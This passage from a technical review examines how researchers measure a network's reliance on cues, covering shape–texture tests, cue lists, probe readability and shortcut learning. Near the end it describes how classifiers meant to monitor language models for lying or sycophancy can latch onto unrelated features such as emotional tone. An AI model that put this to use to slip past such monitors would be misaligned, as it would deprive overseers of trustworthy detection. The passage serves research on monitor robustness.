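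Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. A network trained on ImageNet chooses from 1,000 categories, but the conflict test has only 16. If the network's top answer is "rabbit", which is not among the 16, the test uses a lower-ranked answer such as "cat". Kim and colleagues compared both ways of scoring for a range of CNNs. With the full set of categories, the CNNs' answers matched the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted set, they matched the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. From these averages, shape bias, the share of shape answers among those that match either cue, is 16% with the full set and 40% with the restricted one. With the full set, three quarters of the answers match neither cue and don't count toward this ratio.

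Kim and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and appear only as white contours on black. The other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, and appear only as rearranged patches from inside the object. Each sensitivity score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the network's answers:

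texture preference = texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity).

A correct label ranked first contributes 1, and one ranked second contributes 1/2. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this benchmark and 0.77 on the original conflict images.

These two numbers share a name but measure different things. Each image in the new benchmark shows a single cue, so none contains a conflict. A network that recognises both kinds of image equally well would have a texture preference of 0.5 even if it always followed texture when both cues were present. The comparison also depends on the choice of categories, since the shapes and textures belong to different objects. People recognised 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images, while the CNNs averaged 46% and 63%, so the CNNs were still closer to human accuracy on texture than on shape.

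To validate the benchmark, Kim and colleagues checked whether it gave the results they expected for 32 versions of ResNet-50. They expected four families of training methods to increase the preference for shape, and a fifth, adversarial training, to have no effect. The new benchmark's results matched all five expectations, while those of the original conflict test matched two and showed a large shift towards shape after adversarial training. This is good evidence for the new benchmark only if the expectations are correct. The fifth may not be, because adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels, could plausibly change which cue the network follows when the two conflict. The separate sensitivity scores are more informative, because they show that adversarial training did not make the networks better at recognising either cue alone.

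### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues went back to removing cues, suppressing one at a time in 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories. To suppress global shape, they cut the image into 9 squares and shuffled them, which breaks up the outline of the object but leaves fairly large parts intact. To suppress local shape, they did the same with 36 squares. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping most edges, and colour by converting the image to greyscale.

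Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The score is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
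| ConvNeXtV2 (modern CNN) | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| ViT (transformer) | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained on images with captions) | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's score on images without local shape, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the standard version's low score. They note that modern training often includes images with missing or pasted-in rectangles, so some of the improvement may come from practice with images that resemble shuffled squares.

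The table gives less support to shape in general than the paper's title might suggest. Standard ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy without texture than without global shape. The same was true of 11 of the 12 networks that Burgert and colleagues tested, whereas people showed the opposite pattern. Geirhos and colleagues had described the texture bias as a tendency to use "local textures instead of global object shapes". When texture is compared with global shape, the removal test weakly agrees with the conflict test. The case for shape depends on local shape, which could count as one cue, several, or part of texture under different definitions of the cues.

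Some of the loss also comes from the method of removal, because shuffling squares creates straight lines where the pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only these lines onto the intact photographs. With a grid of 8 by 8 squares, the lines alone reduced standard ResNet-50's score to 54%, while the full shuffle reduced it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the lines and 35% with the shuffle. The lines therefore explain only part of the effect, though a large part in ResNet-50, the network with the most striking result. They may also interrupt some contours, so this control doesn't completely separate the artefact from the loss of shape.

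Further tests removed two cues at a time. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then adapted to other collections of photographs, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and close to chance with only colour. Networks trained on medical images instead depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, as one might expect for categories such as fields and residential areas.

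### How the two tests can disagree about one network

A conflict test shows which of two cues a network follows when they indicate different classes, and a removal test shows how much its performance drops when one cue is missing. Burgert and colleagues call the first property preference and the second reliance, although reliance in the broader sense includes both. The two tests can give opposite results for the same network.

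Suppose that 30% of ordinary photographs show a distinctive texture and all of them show a recognisable shape. A network with a fallback rule uses the texture when it is visible and the shape otherwise. Conflict images always show a distinctive texture, so the network always follows it and has a shape bias of 0%. Removing texture from ordinary photographs does not reduce the network's accuracy, because it can use the shape instead. If shape is removed, the network can still classify the 30% of photographs that have a distinctive texture, but it must guess on the rest. With 16 categories, its accuracy falls from 100% to about 34%. The conflict test therefore correctly shows that the network prefers texture, and the removal test correctly shows that it depends on shape.

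A network can also have a strong preference but lose nothing from any single removal. Let shape and texture each be +1 for a cat, −1 for an elephant and 0 when removed, and let the score be

s = 0.6 · shape + 0.4 · texture,

with the answer "cat" if s is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. Shape wins every conflict, by 0.6 to 0.4, so shape bias is 100%. But if someone removes the shape from an ordinary picture of a cat, s is still 0.4 and the answer is still "cat". The cues are redundant whenever they agree, and a removal test that looks only at accuracy finds no dependence on either.

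Nobody has shown that the fallback rule describes a real ResNet-50. The rule fits the result that shape alone supports higher accuracy than texture alone, but so do many other rules. A more direct test would be to sort ordinary photographs by whether texture alone is enough for the network to classify them correctly, and then remove shape from each group. Under the fallback rule, accuracy would fall only in the group where texture is not enough.

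The better test depends on which inputs a developer expects. A stone statue of a cat presents a conflict, because its shape indicates a cat and its surface indicates stone. An out-of-focus camera weakens texture without adding another object's texture, so a removal test is closer to this case. In both tests, the result depends on what replaces the original cue, as it does for every measure of reliance.

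### Matching removals by the damage they do

Comparing two removals is fair only if they are equally strong. Suppose a network depends equally on shape and texture, but a researcher destroys 80% of the shape information and only 40% of the texture information. The network will lose more accuracy from the shape removal, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it depends more on shape.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much their methods removed. On average, bilateral filtering reduced their measures of fine detail to about 52% of the original, and shuffling with 36 squares reduced their measures of edge structure to about 18%. But these percentages are not on a common scale. Moving a photograph five pixels to the side sharply reduces the measures of edge structure, although the object keeps its shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*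 (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that removals should be matched by how much category information they destroy.

Their Semantic Degradation Index estimates this loss without using any of the networks under test. They divide each image into 21 regions: the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths. A wavelet transform measures how strongly patterns of different sizes and directions appear in each region. A statistical procedure then compresses these measurements to at most 512 numbers and finds, from unaltered images only, the combinations of those numbers that best separate the 16 categories.

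Altered images go through the same steps. The researchers then calculate how well the categories separate:

J = spread between category averages / spread of images within categories.

The index is

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original).

If J falls from 2 for the original images to 1.5 after blurring, the SDI is 0.25, meaning that blurring removed a quarter of the separation. A shape distortion with the same SDI counts as equally damaging, so the networks' accuracy under the two can be compared.

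Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends an image smoothly and doesn't create the lines that appear when an image is cut into squares and shuffled. They varied the strength of both and compared the results wherever the index values overlapped. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, which the researchers interpret as stronger reliance on texture.

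They attribute the difference between their results and those of Burgert and colleagues to matching, but most of that difference already appears in their own results before matching. The table gives the accuracy each CNN kept at one representative setting.

| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
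| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

Four of the five networks already lost more accuracy under blur. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet, so most of the reversal must come from something else, most likely the new way of suppressing shape. ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy under grid distortion, compared with 28% for the standard version after shuffling with 36 squares. The new way of suppressing texture seems less important, because Burgert and colleagues also tried Gaussian blur, as well as rotating the squares instead of shuffling them, and found broadly similar patterns. Both of their methods for suppressing shape cut the image into squares.

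### Problems with the yardstick

The index measures the information that a set of handcrafted measurements captures, which may differ from what a CNN or a person can use. If these measurements capture little of what blur destroys, a severe blur will get a low index value. Jiang and colleagues would then be comparing it with a mild distortion, and the CNNs would appear to depend more on texture than they do. If the measurements miss the damage from distortion, the error goes the other way. The researchers repeated the analysis with three other formulas for separation and found broadly consistent trends. Repeating it with different measurements, such as the activations of a network outside the comparison, would be a stronger check.

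The procedure may also overfit. It uses up to 512 numbers per image but only 800 images, and the researchers calculate the original separation on the same images they used to fit it. Some of that separation may reflect accidental details of these images, which almost any alteration would disturb. The index might then partly measure how much an image has changed, whether or not the change affects its category.

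Human accuracy could serve as an alternative standard. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 scored 49 percentage points below people when local shape was removed, 18 points below when texture was removed, and 13 points below when global shape was removed. By this standard, the network depends heavily on local shape, even though shuffling makes the task harder for people too. But people also rely on shape and texture to different degrees, so they are not a neutral standard either. The removals can't be matched by how much they reduce the tested network's own accuracy, because the two cues would then always look equally important.

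Matching also doesn't ensure that each method removes only the intended cue. Blur softens the edges that define shape as well as the details that define texture. Jiang and colleagues found that blur reduced one measure of edge structure to 57% of its original value. Bilateral filtering, which Burgert and colleagues used, left the same measure at about 86%.

In an older study, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on repainted images, and it had a strong shape bias. On a benchmark of corrupted images, its error score for out-of-focus blur was 88.8, compared with 74.7 for the standard network, although it had lower error scores for noise. If blur mainly removed texture, the shape-biased network should have coped with it better than the standard one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on sharp edges. A large loss of accuracy under blur can therefore come from dependence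 on shape.

### Which verdicts contradict each other

The clearest contradiction is between Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues. Both measure how much accuracy CNNs lose when shape or texture is removed from ordinary photographs, but they rank the two cues in opposite orders. Each ranking comes from particular removal methods, and it applies to shape and texture in general only if cutting an image into 36 squares and bending it smoothly are both good ways to remove shape. These two methods have very different effects on accuracy, which suggests that they remove different things. Testing the same networks with both shape methods and both texture methods, and plotting all four results against the same index, would show how much of the contradiction remains.

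The conflict test and the removal test of Burgert and colleagues don't contradict each other, because a network can follow texture in a conflict and still lose more accuracy without local shape than without texture, as the fallback rule does. The disagreement is about why CNNs followed the texture. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the networks may have responded to local shapes inside the texture images, such as the individual bottles in a bottle texture. Conflict images with purer textures that cover only the object could test this.

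The texture preferences of 0.77 and 0.49 for ResNet-50 are also compatible, because one comes from images with two competing cues and the other from images with a single cue. Kim and colleagues do contradict the earlier work on whether style transfer produces recognisable cues, and their tests with people support their view.

Agreement between studies can be misleading for the same reason. Geirhos et al. and Jiang et al. both conclude that CNNs favour texture, but the later result doesn't replicate the earlier one. A network could lose more accuracy under blur than under distortion and still follow shape whenever shape and texture conflict.

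## How the list of cues changes the answer

The dispute over shape and texture depends partly on whether local shape counts as its own cue, as part of shape, or as part of texture. The same problem arises even when we know a model's rule exactly. Suppose a classifier outputs "waterbird" whenever the background is water, regardless of the bird. If A is the bird's shape and B is the background, the classifier relies fully on B.

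We can also describe the same photographs by A and a different cue, D, which is 1 if the bird and the background don't match and 0 if they do. That is, D = A XOR B, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. This description loses no information, because A and D determine the background, B = A XOR D.

| Photograph | A | B | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
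| Landbird on water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the list of cues is A and B, then B is pivotal at every input and A at none. If the list is A and D, both cues are pivotal at every input, because changing either one while keeping the other fixed changes the background. The same classifier, on the same photographs, therefore relies fully on one cue under the first list and partially on two under the second.

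The list of cues determines what stays fixed when one cue changes, so changing A alone means different things under different lists. Starting from a gull at sea, a tester who uses A and B replaces the gull with a sparrow and keeps the sea, whereas a tester who uses A and D has to keep the bird matched to its background and so also replaces the sea with a forest.

### What a new list can't change

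A model that follows the rule "A AND B" or "A OR B" relies only partially on the listed cues, whichever two cues are on the list. For two yes-or-no cues to tell the four kinds of photograph apart, each cue must be 1 for exactly two kinds. The rules "A alone", "B alone" and "A XOR B" also output 1 for exactly two kinds, so each can be a cue on some list, and a model that follows the rule then relies fully on that cue. AND outputs 1 for one kind and OR for three, so neither can be a cue on such a list.

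With a longer list, more models can be described as relying fully on a single cue. With three yes-or-no cues, a majority vote outputs 1 for four of the eight kinds of input, so "most of the cues are present" can itself be a cue, and a model that takes the vote relies fully on it. If cues can have more than two values, even a model that computes AND can rely fully on a single cue, which records which of the four kinds the photograph belongs to. At the extreme, someone could list the model's own answer as a property of the input, and every model would rely fully on that. Choosing a list therefore requires reasons beyond the model's answers.

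### Human concepts, causes and independent variation

One reason to list the bird and the background is that people have words for them and have to act on the result. A developer who hears that a classifier follows the background knows to collect photographs of waterbirds on land. "It follows the XOR of the bird and the mismatch" is equivalent but much less helpful. However, people also have words for relations like D, such as "out of place", and a network may respond to properties that have no name. According to the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a network could work entirely by manipulating simple internal variables without many of those variables matching any concept people can interpret.

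A less subjective reason to list the cues as A and B is that they have separate causes. The bird's species determines its shape, and the photographer's location determines the background. On a different coast, the backgrounds may change while gulls keep their shape. D has no separate cause in nature, so a list of A and B makes it easier to predict what will change in new data.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, though, and its causes may be different. To put 95% of birds on a matching background, a program could pick a bird, toss a weighted coin to decide whether the background should match, and then choose the background. A and D would then be the causes and B the result. Causes also explain how the images were made, but the classifier may process them differently.

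A third option is to list cues that a tester can vary independently. With an image editor, a tester can replace the bird and leave the background alone, but changing A while keeping D fixed takes two edits. Since reliance concerns the effects of changes, this is probably the best practical reason for using A and B. But which cues qualify depends on the available tools, and some familiar cues, such as the symmetry of a skin lesion, do not qualify.

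Choosing the list whose cues are statistically independent in the data can even lead to the other list. In the Waterbirds training set, A and B are strongly correlated, but A and D are independent because D is 1 for 5% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds. In the balanced test set, A is independent of both B and D, so this criterion doesn't distinguish between the lists.

### Looking for the network's own variables

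Researchers could also base the list on what the network computes. If its layers compute B but not D, a list with B describes the mechanism better than one with D.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an example that seems to support this approach. Researchers probed a network trained on the board game Othello to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes made many errors, while nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Linear probes later succeeded when researchers labeled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move. The two ways of labeling a piece also differ by an XOR. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true.

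In language models, however, linear probes can sometimes read a cue and its XOR with another cue equally well. The main evidence comes from informal experiments in early 2024 with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were about 3,000 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada". Half contained "not". Half began with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:". It is not obvious why the model would compute whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, yet a linear probe on its 14th layer identified this XOR almost perfectly in held-out statements. A probe that could read only the two separate cues would have reached about 75% accuracy, because OR agrees with XOR in three of the four combinations.

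Shuffling the model's weights left both cues readable but reduced accuracy on the XOR to 75% or less. The XOR was therefore readable because of training, not just because there were thousands of activations to choose from. But with a different model and a set of product reviews, accuracy on the XOR was no higher than 75%. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, it exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. Black and white were hard to read in the Othello network, which is another reason to doubt that networks make every XOR readable.

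There are two main explanations for why a network would make an XOR readable. The XOR may be useful, because a linear readout with access to A, B and A XOR B can compute any yes-or-no function of A and B. Or it may be a by-product. If the components that compute A consistently respond slightly differently when B is present, a probe can use the difference to read the XOR.

A toy network from Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, shows how a by-product can arise. Newgas trained 1,000 neurons and a linear readout to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, only three of which were active at a time. For any pair A and B, the neurons fell into four groups, whose typical outputs (ignoring the other inputs) were

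- n₁ = max(0, 0.1A + 0.1B + 0.05)
- n₂ = max(0, 0.1A − 0.25B + 0.05)
- n₃ = max(0, −0.25A + 0.1B + 0.05)
- n₄ = max(0, −0.25A − 0.25B + 0.05)

The combination 4 · (n₁ + n₄ − n₂ − n₃) equals A AND B. As Newgas points out, other combinations of the same neurons can produce any other truth table, such as 20/3 · (n₂ + n₃ − 2n₄) for A XOR B. A probe could therefore read the XOR from a network that learned only ANDs and never used an XOR.

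### Why probes still work on new data

If XORs are easy to read, it is surprising that probes generalise. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for A using only statements without "not", so that B = 0. A and D are then tied cues, so the probe can use either. If the activations vary equally along a direction for A and a direction for D, the probe that best separates the two classes has the score A + D. In statements with "not", D = 1 − A, so the score is always 1 and the probe can't distinguish A = 0 from A = 1.

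The probe works if the direction for A is stronger. Suppose the activations are 2A along one direction and D along the other. The best-separating score is then 4A + D, which is 0 or 5 in the training data, so the threshold is 2.5. In statements with "not", the scores are 1 and 4, still on the correct sides of the threshold.

LLaMA-2-13B seems closer to this case, since its activations varied more with the separate cues than with their XOR. Newgas's neurons suggest another reason why probes might favour plain cues. With no constant term, reading A from the four groups requires weights of at most 4, while reading the XOR requires weights of up to 13.3, and methods for fitting probes often penalise large weights. However, favouring plain cues does not fully protect a probe when another cue changes. In LLaMA-2-13B, a probe for whether a statement was true transferred well from "Alice" to "Bob"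 but less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

A successful linear probe therefore can't show that a variable belongs to the network's own list. Probe accuracy can't rank the candidates either, because the scores for different variables have no common scale (*Beyond Decodability*, 2026).

Intervening on the activations gives better evidence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Disabling directions important to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Disabling the same number of directions important only to the probe changed 6%, and disabling random directions changed 1%.

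Editing a photograph to change B while keeping A the same also changes D, so it can't show whether the network uses B or D. If B and D have separate directions, a researcher can move the activations along D's direction alone. But this produces combinations such as A = B = D = 1, which can't occur in any photograph, so the network's response may not show how it works on real photographs.

### Readable variables need not be the steps of a computation

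Interpretability researchers often treat directions in a network's activation space as the variables of a program, but several programs can fit the same activations. Suppose a layer has four distinct activation patterns, one for each combination of bird type and background in Waterbirds. Two variables, bird type and background, can describe these patterns, and so can four variables, one for each combination.

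A sparse autoencoder is trained to favour descriptions in which few directions are active at a time. Given enough directions, it may therefore assign one to "waterbird on land" and one to each of the other three kinds of image, even if the network computes the bird and the background separately. With many more directions, it could assign one to every training image. Dividing the images into four kinds is still useful for testing, because a researcher can check the classifier's behaviour on each kind, but it doesn't show that the network computes with these four variables.

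Even small networks can use unexpected steps. A network trained to add hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2, can represent each number by sines and cosines. A person would list the two numbers as the cues and might never think of their sines. Researchers first described the step that combines these values as multiplication, and later as approximating an integral.

Agreement is harder to reach in large models. *The Story So Far*, a commentary on this research, reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A direction that seemed to represent "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text. Regular geometry isn't reliable evidence either. Earlier work found that related categories form regular shapes in a language model's activations, but Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same shapes for random concepts.

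### A chest drain that may be several cues

A cue with a single name can also be several cues. Fel and colleagues studied pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease.

The researchers made pneumothorax and drains perfectly correlated in 1,152 training images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Half of the images showed both, and half showed neither. The 100 test patients included 25 with each of the four combinations. The researchers froze RAD-DINO, a vision network for X-rays, and trained a linear readout on its 768 output activations. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training data balanced across the four groups.

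Next, they penalised the readout's dependence on the drain, as they had done for the background in Waterbirds. A single direction, calculated from images with drain labels, was enough to close most of the gap.

They also looked for the shortcut without using drain labels. They took the 120 sparse-autoencoder directions that best separated images with and without pneumothorax, and showed a language model the five X-rays that activated each one most strongly. They kept 24 directions when they prompted the model to look for tubes, drains, catheters and lines. A more general prompt, which covered anything that could predict pneumothorax without being evidence of it and didn't mention drains, led them to keep 38 directions, including 18 of the first 24. Those 38 responded to ECG leads, printed text and the borders of the image as well as tubes. Such cues can be informative for mundane reasons.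 For example, the text may show that the X-ray came from a portable machine, which hospitals often use for patients who are too ill to move.

The researchers used the selected directions to score 600 images, then paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones from patients with the same diagnosis. The average difference within pairs gave one direction, and the main ways the differences varied gave seven more. Penalising dependence on the whole eight-dimensional subspace worked better than penalising it on one direction, even when the pairs came from drain labels. With the language model's selections, several penalties matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training.

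This is a low standard, since 56% of 25 patients is 14, close to what guessing would give. One patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little. The researchers also chose the number of dimensions using only 100 other patients.

Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of the larger subspace. The readout may use one cue with many values, because drains differ in side, course and position, and one direction may not capture them all. Alternatively, it may use several cues, because the language model may have found others that go with the label, such as other lines and image borders.

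The number of dimensions can't establish how many cues there are. The activations for a drain at different angles may form a circle, which takes two dimensions for one cue, and two cues can share a direction. The prompt about tubes worked about as well as the general one, which suggests that ECG leads and borders added little. But its wording, "tubes, drains, catheters and lines", already covers several devices, and a patient with a drain may well have others.

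A more direct test would edit the drain, the ECG leads and the text out of the X-rays one at a time. If removing the leads changes the readout's score even in images with no drain, the leads need their own entry on the list of cues.

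## Which forms of reliance training produces

Editing the drain, the leads and the text out of an X-ray shows which of them one trained classifier relies on. A second network trained on the same X-rays may rely on something else, because different cues can predict the label equally well. A developer about to train a network therefore needs to ask which cues the training method tends to make networks use, and which cues any accurate model would have to use.

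Suppose A and B are tied cues and a developer's network follows "A alone". This network relies fully on A, but accuracy doesn't require A, since "B alone" is just as accurate. The training method might produce "A alone" every time or only on this occasion, and the developer would have to train more networks to find out.

### What any accurate model must rely on

To find out what accuracy requires, Fisher and colleagues look at many models at once. They choose a type of model, a reference model f_ref that predicts well, and a tolerance ε. They then consider every model f of that type whose expected loss satisfies

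e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε.

The Rashomon set is the set of accurate models of a given type, named after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. A model's reliance on a cue is the factor by which scrambling the cue multiplies the model's loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set, and it doesn't depend on the training algorithm. If the lowest value is high, every accurate model of this type relies heavily on the cue. A developer can drop the cue with little loss of accuracy if the highest value is close to 1.

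Algorithm reliance compares the losses of two models, one trained with the cue and one without it. The table applies both measures to tied cues with balanced labels and ε = 0, so only the four perfectly accurate rules qualify. It gives the added error because the ordinary error is zero. In the last row, both cues come from the same other example.

| Cues scrambled or withheld | Lowest added error among accurate models | Highest added error among accurate models | Added error after retraining without them |
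|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| B | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| A and B together | ½ | ½ | ½ |

An accurate model can ignore either cue but not both.

Fisher and colleagues illustrate the measures with points on a plane. One class clusters around the origin and the other lies around a circle of radius 1, both with some noise. The models are polynomials of up to third degree in the coordinates x₁ and x₂. The reference model's decision boundary is an oval around the central cluster, and scrambling x₁ multiplies its loss by 3.47. To measure algorithm reliance, they train a second model on x₂ alone. It makes many errors, because points at the far left and right of the circle have the same x₂ as points in the centre. Its model reliance on x₁ is 1, since x₁ is not an input.

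The model class reliance analysis covers polynomials whose test loss is at most about 10% above the reference model's. The plotted ones all have oval decision boundaries, and a model whose oval is stretched along x₁ relies less on x₁. These models differ in how much they rely on each coordinate, but they all use roughly the same rule, which assigns a point to the outer class if a weighted sum of its squared coordinates is large enough.

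The same approach can provide information about models that outsiders cannot inspect, such as the one behind COMPAS, a proprietary score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Fisher and colleagues trained flexible models to predict, from public records, the COMPAS violence scores of 3,373 defendants in Florida.

| Information | Model reliance of the reference model | Model class reliance | Algorithm reliance |
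|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.87 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the loss of any accurate model of this type by at most 56%, while scrambling the other information raises it by at least 77%. Applying these ranges to COMPAS requires assuming that some accurate model of this type relies on each group of cues as much as COMPAS does. The researchers count COMPAS's reliance on unmeasured stand-ins for race and sex as part of its reliance on race and sex.

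Fisher and colleagues described calculating such ranges for neural networks as an open problem. Training many accurate networks gives part of the range, because each network's reliance must lie within it. But training may never produce the accurate networks at either end.

### Networks compared with an optimal classifier

To measure what training adds, Hermann and colleagues developed a controlled test with two cues, a shortcut and a more predictive "core" cue. They set the predictivity and the availability of each cue separately. Because they generated the data themselves, they could also calculate the optimal classifier and subtract its reliance from the network's:

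shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

Reliance here is their difference score, which is +1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core cue. Shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's, because using the weaker cue is often correct. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 and a noise correlation of 0.6, the optimal classifier scores about −0.67 on their grid of test points. A network that weighed the cues evenly would score 0 and so have a shortcut bias of 0.67.

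When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. If a cue was sufficiently more available, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks had hardly any bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it.

A theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer supports these results. Let a be a cue's amplification and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which increases with predictivity. Availability creates no bias in a linear network, but with the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), the network's output is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a · μ. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04, so the less predictive cue would dominate if its amplification were more than 1.24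 times the other's. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the proof assumes very little noise and approximates the network's behaviour with a quadratic formula.

### Changing a cue's reliability during training

Hermann and colleagues kept predictivity constant during each training run. But developers often train a network on one dataset and then adapt it to another, where the same cue may be more or less reliable. Park, Lee and colleagues studied how a cue's early reliability affects later reliance on it in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026). They overlaid textures on photographs of ten kinds of object from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and varied the probability p that the texture matched the object. At p = 0.1, the texture carried no information about the object. At p = 1, texture and object were tied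 cues.

One experiment trained only a readout on each of seven frozen image representations, most from pretrained networks. The table gives average results on images with conflicting cues and on images that show mainly one cue.

| Match probability | Conflict: answer matches object | Conflict: answer matches texture | Object without texture: correct | Texture with object suppressed: answer matches texture |
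|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.75 | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
| 1.00 | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |

The last two columns give some information about the form of reliance. A readout that required both cues would do badly whenever one was missing. At p = 0.75, each cue alone often determined the answer, which fits readouts that weigh the cues or accept either one better than readouts that require both. At p = 1, texture dominated, but the readouts still recognised 35.6% of objects without it, compared with 10% for guessing. Partial reliance can therefore remain in readouts trained on tied cues. However, these are averages over seven representations, so some readouts may have used both cues while others used only texture.

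The change from p = 0.75 to p = 1 is much larger than the change from 0.10 to 0.75. At p = 0.75, a quarter of the training images are counterexamples that show which cue the labels describe, but at p = 1 there are none.

Park and colleagues also trained two whole networks in two stages. After early training at p = 0.10, the networks followed the object in 30.5% of conflict images and the texture in 6.8%. After one pass through new training data with a highly predictive texture, they followed the object in 4.7% and the texture in 82.7%. After 48 passes, they followed the texture in every conflict image, whatever the early value of p had been. Early training with an unreliable texture therefore didn't prevent reliance on texture in the long run. Degrading the early images while leaving the texture predictive didn't prevent it either.

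The architecture can matter as much as the data. In a similar experiment, Park and colleagues trained two small networks on digits whose textures were perfectly predictive from the start of training. On conflict images, the convolutional network identified 3.2% of the digits correctly, while a network that used attention between patches identified 48.0%.

### A strength for each text feature

In 2026, experiments on language models tested tied cues on a much larger scale. The researchers defined 37 text features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false. They could build all four combinations for 663 pairs of features. Each pair can be tied in two ways, which gives 1,326 contests. For example, a classifier might learn to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, or Spanish prose from English code.

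Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that they had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same topics, so the topic didn't reveal the class. For each contest, the researchers trained two main kinds of classifier. One was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, fine-tuned to read a passage and answer "X" or "Y". The other was a linear probe on the original model's activations, averaged over the passage.

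A classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose next had to classify passages from the two unseen cells, Spanish prose and English code. For each cell, the researchers calculated the average log-odds of the answer that matched one feature, here language, over the answer that matched the other. Log-odds of 0 mean that both answers are equally likely, and log-odds of 5 favour one of them by about 148 to 1. The margin between features A and B is the average over the two cells:

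margin(A, B) = ½ · (log-odds for A in one unseen cell + log-odds for A in the other).

They found that a single number per feature, its strength s, predicts most of these margins:

margin(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. If language has a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the predicted margin is 5 in favour of language.

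To test this model, the researchers left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from the other pairs, and predicted the omitted pair's margin. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

Language and leetspeak, a spelling style that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for developers who train monitors on imperfect data, because a classifier can learn almost any accompanying feature instead of the one they want to detect. In one contest, the training data paired lying with an emotional tone and truth with a flat one. The classifier then labeled an emotional passage as lying, though it correctly stated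 that adults have 206 bones, and labeled a flat passage as truthful, though every sentence in it was false.

Making the weaker feature more extreme moved the fine-tuned classifiers towards it by an average of about 3.7 in log-odds, but moved the probes by only 0.22. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also helped the fine-tuned classifiers but barely affected the probes. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, naming the feature worked even when that feature was lying.

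### Why strength depends on the training method

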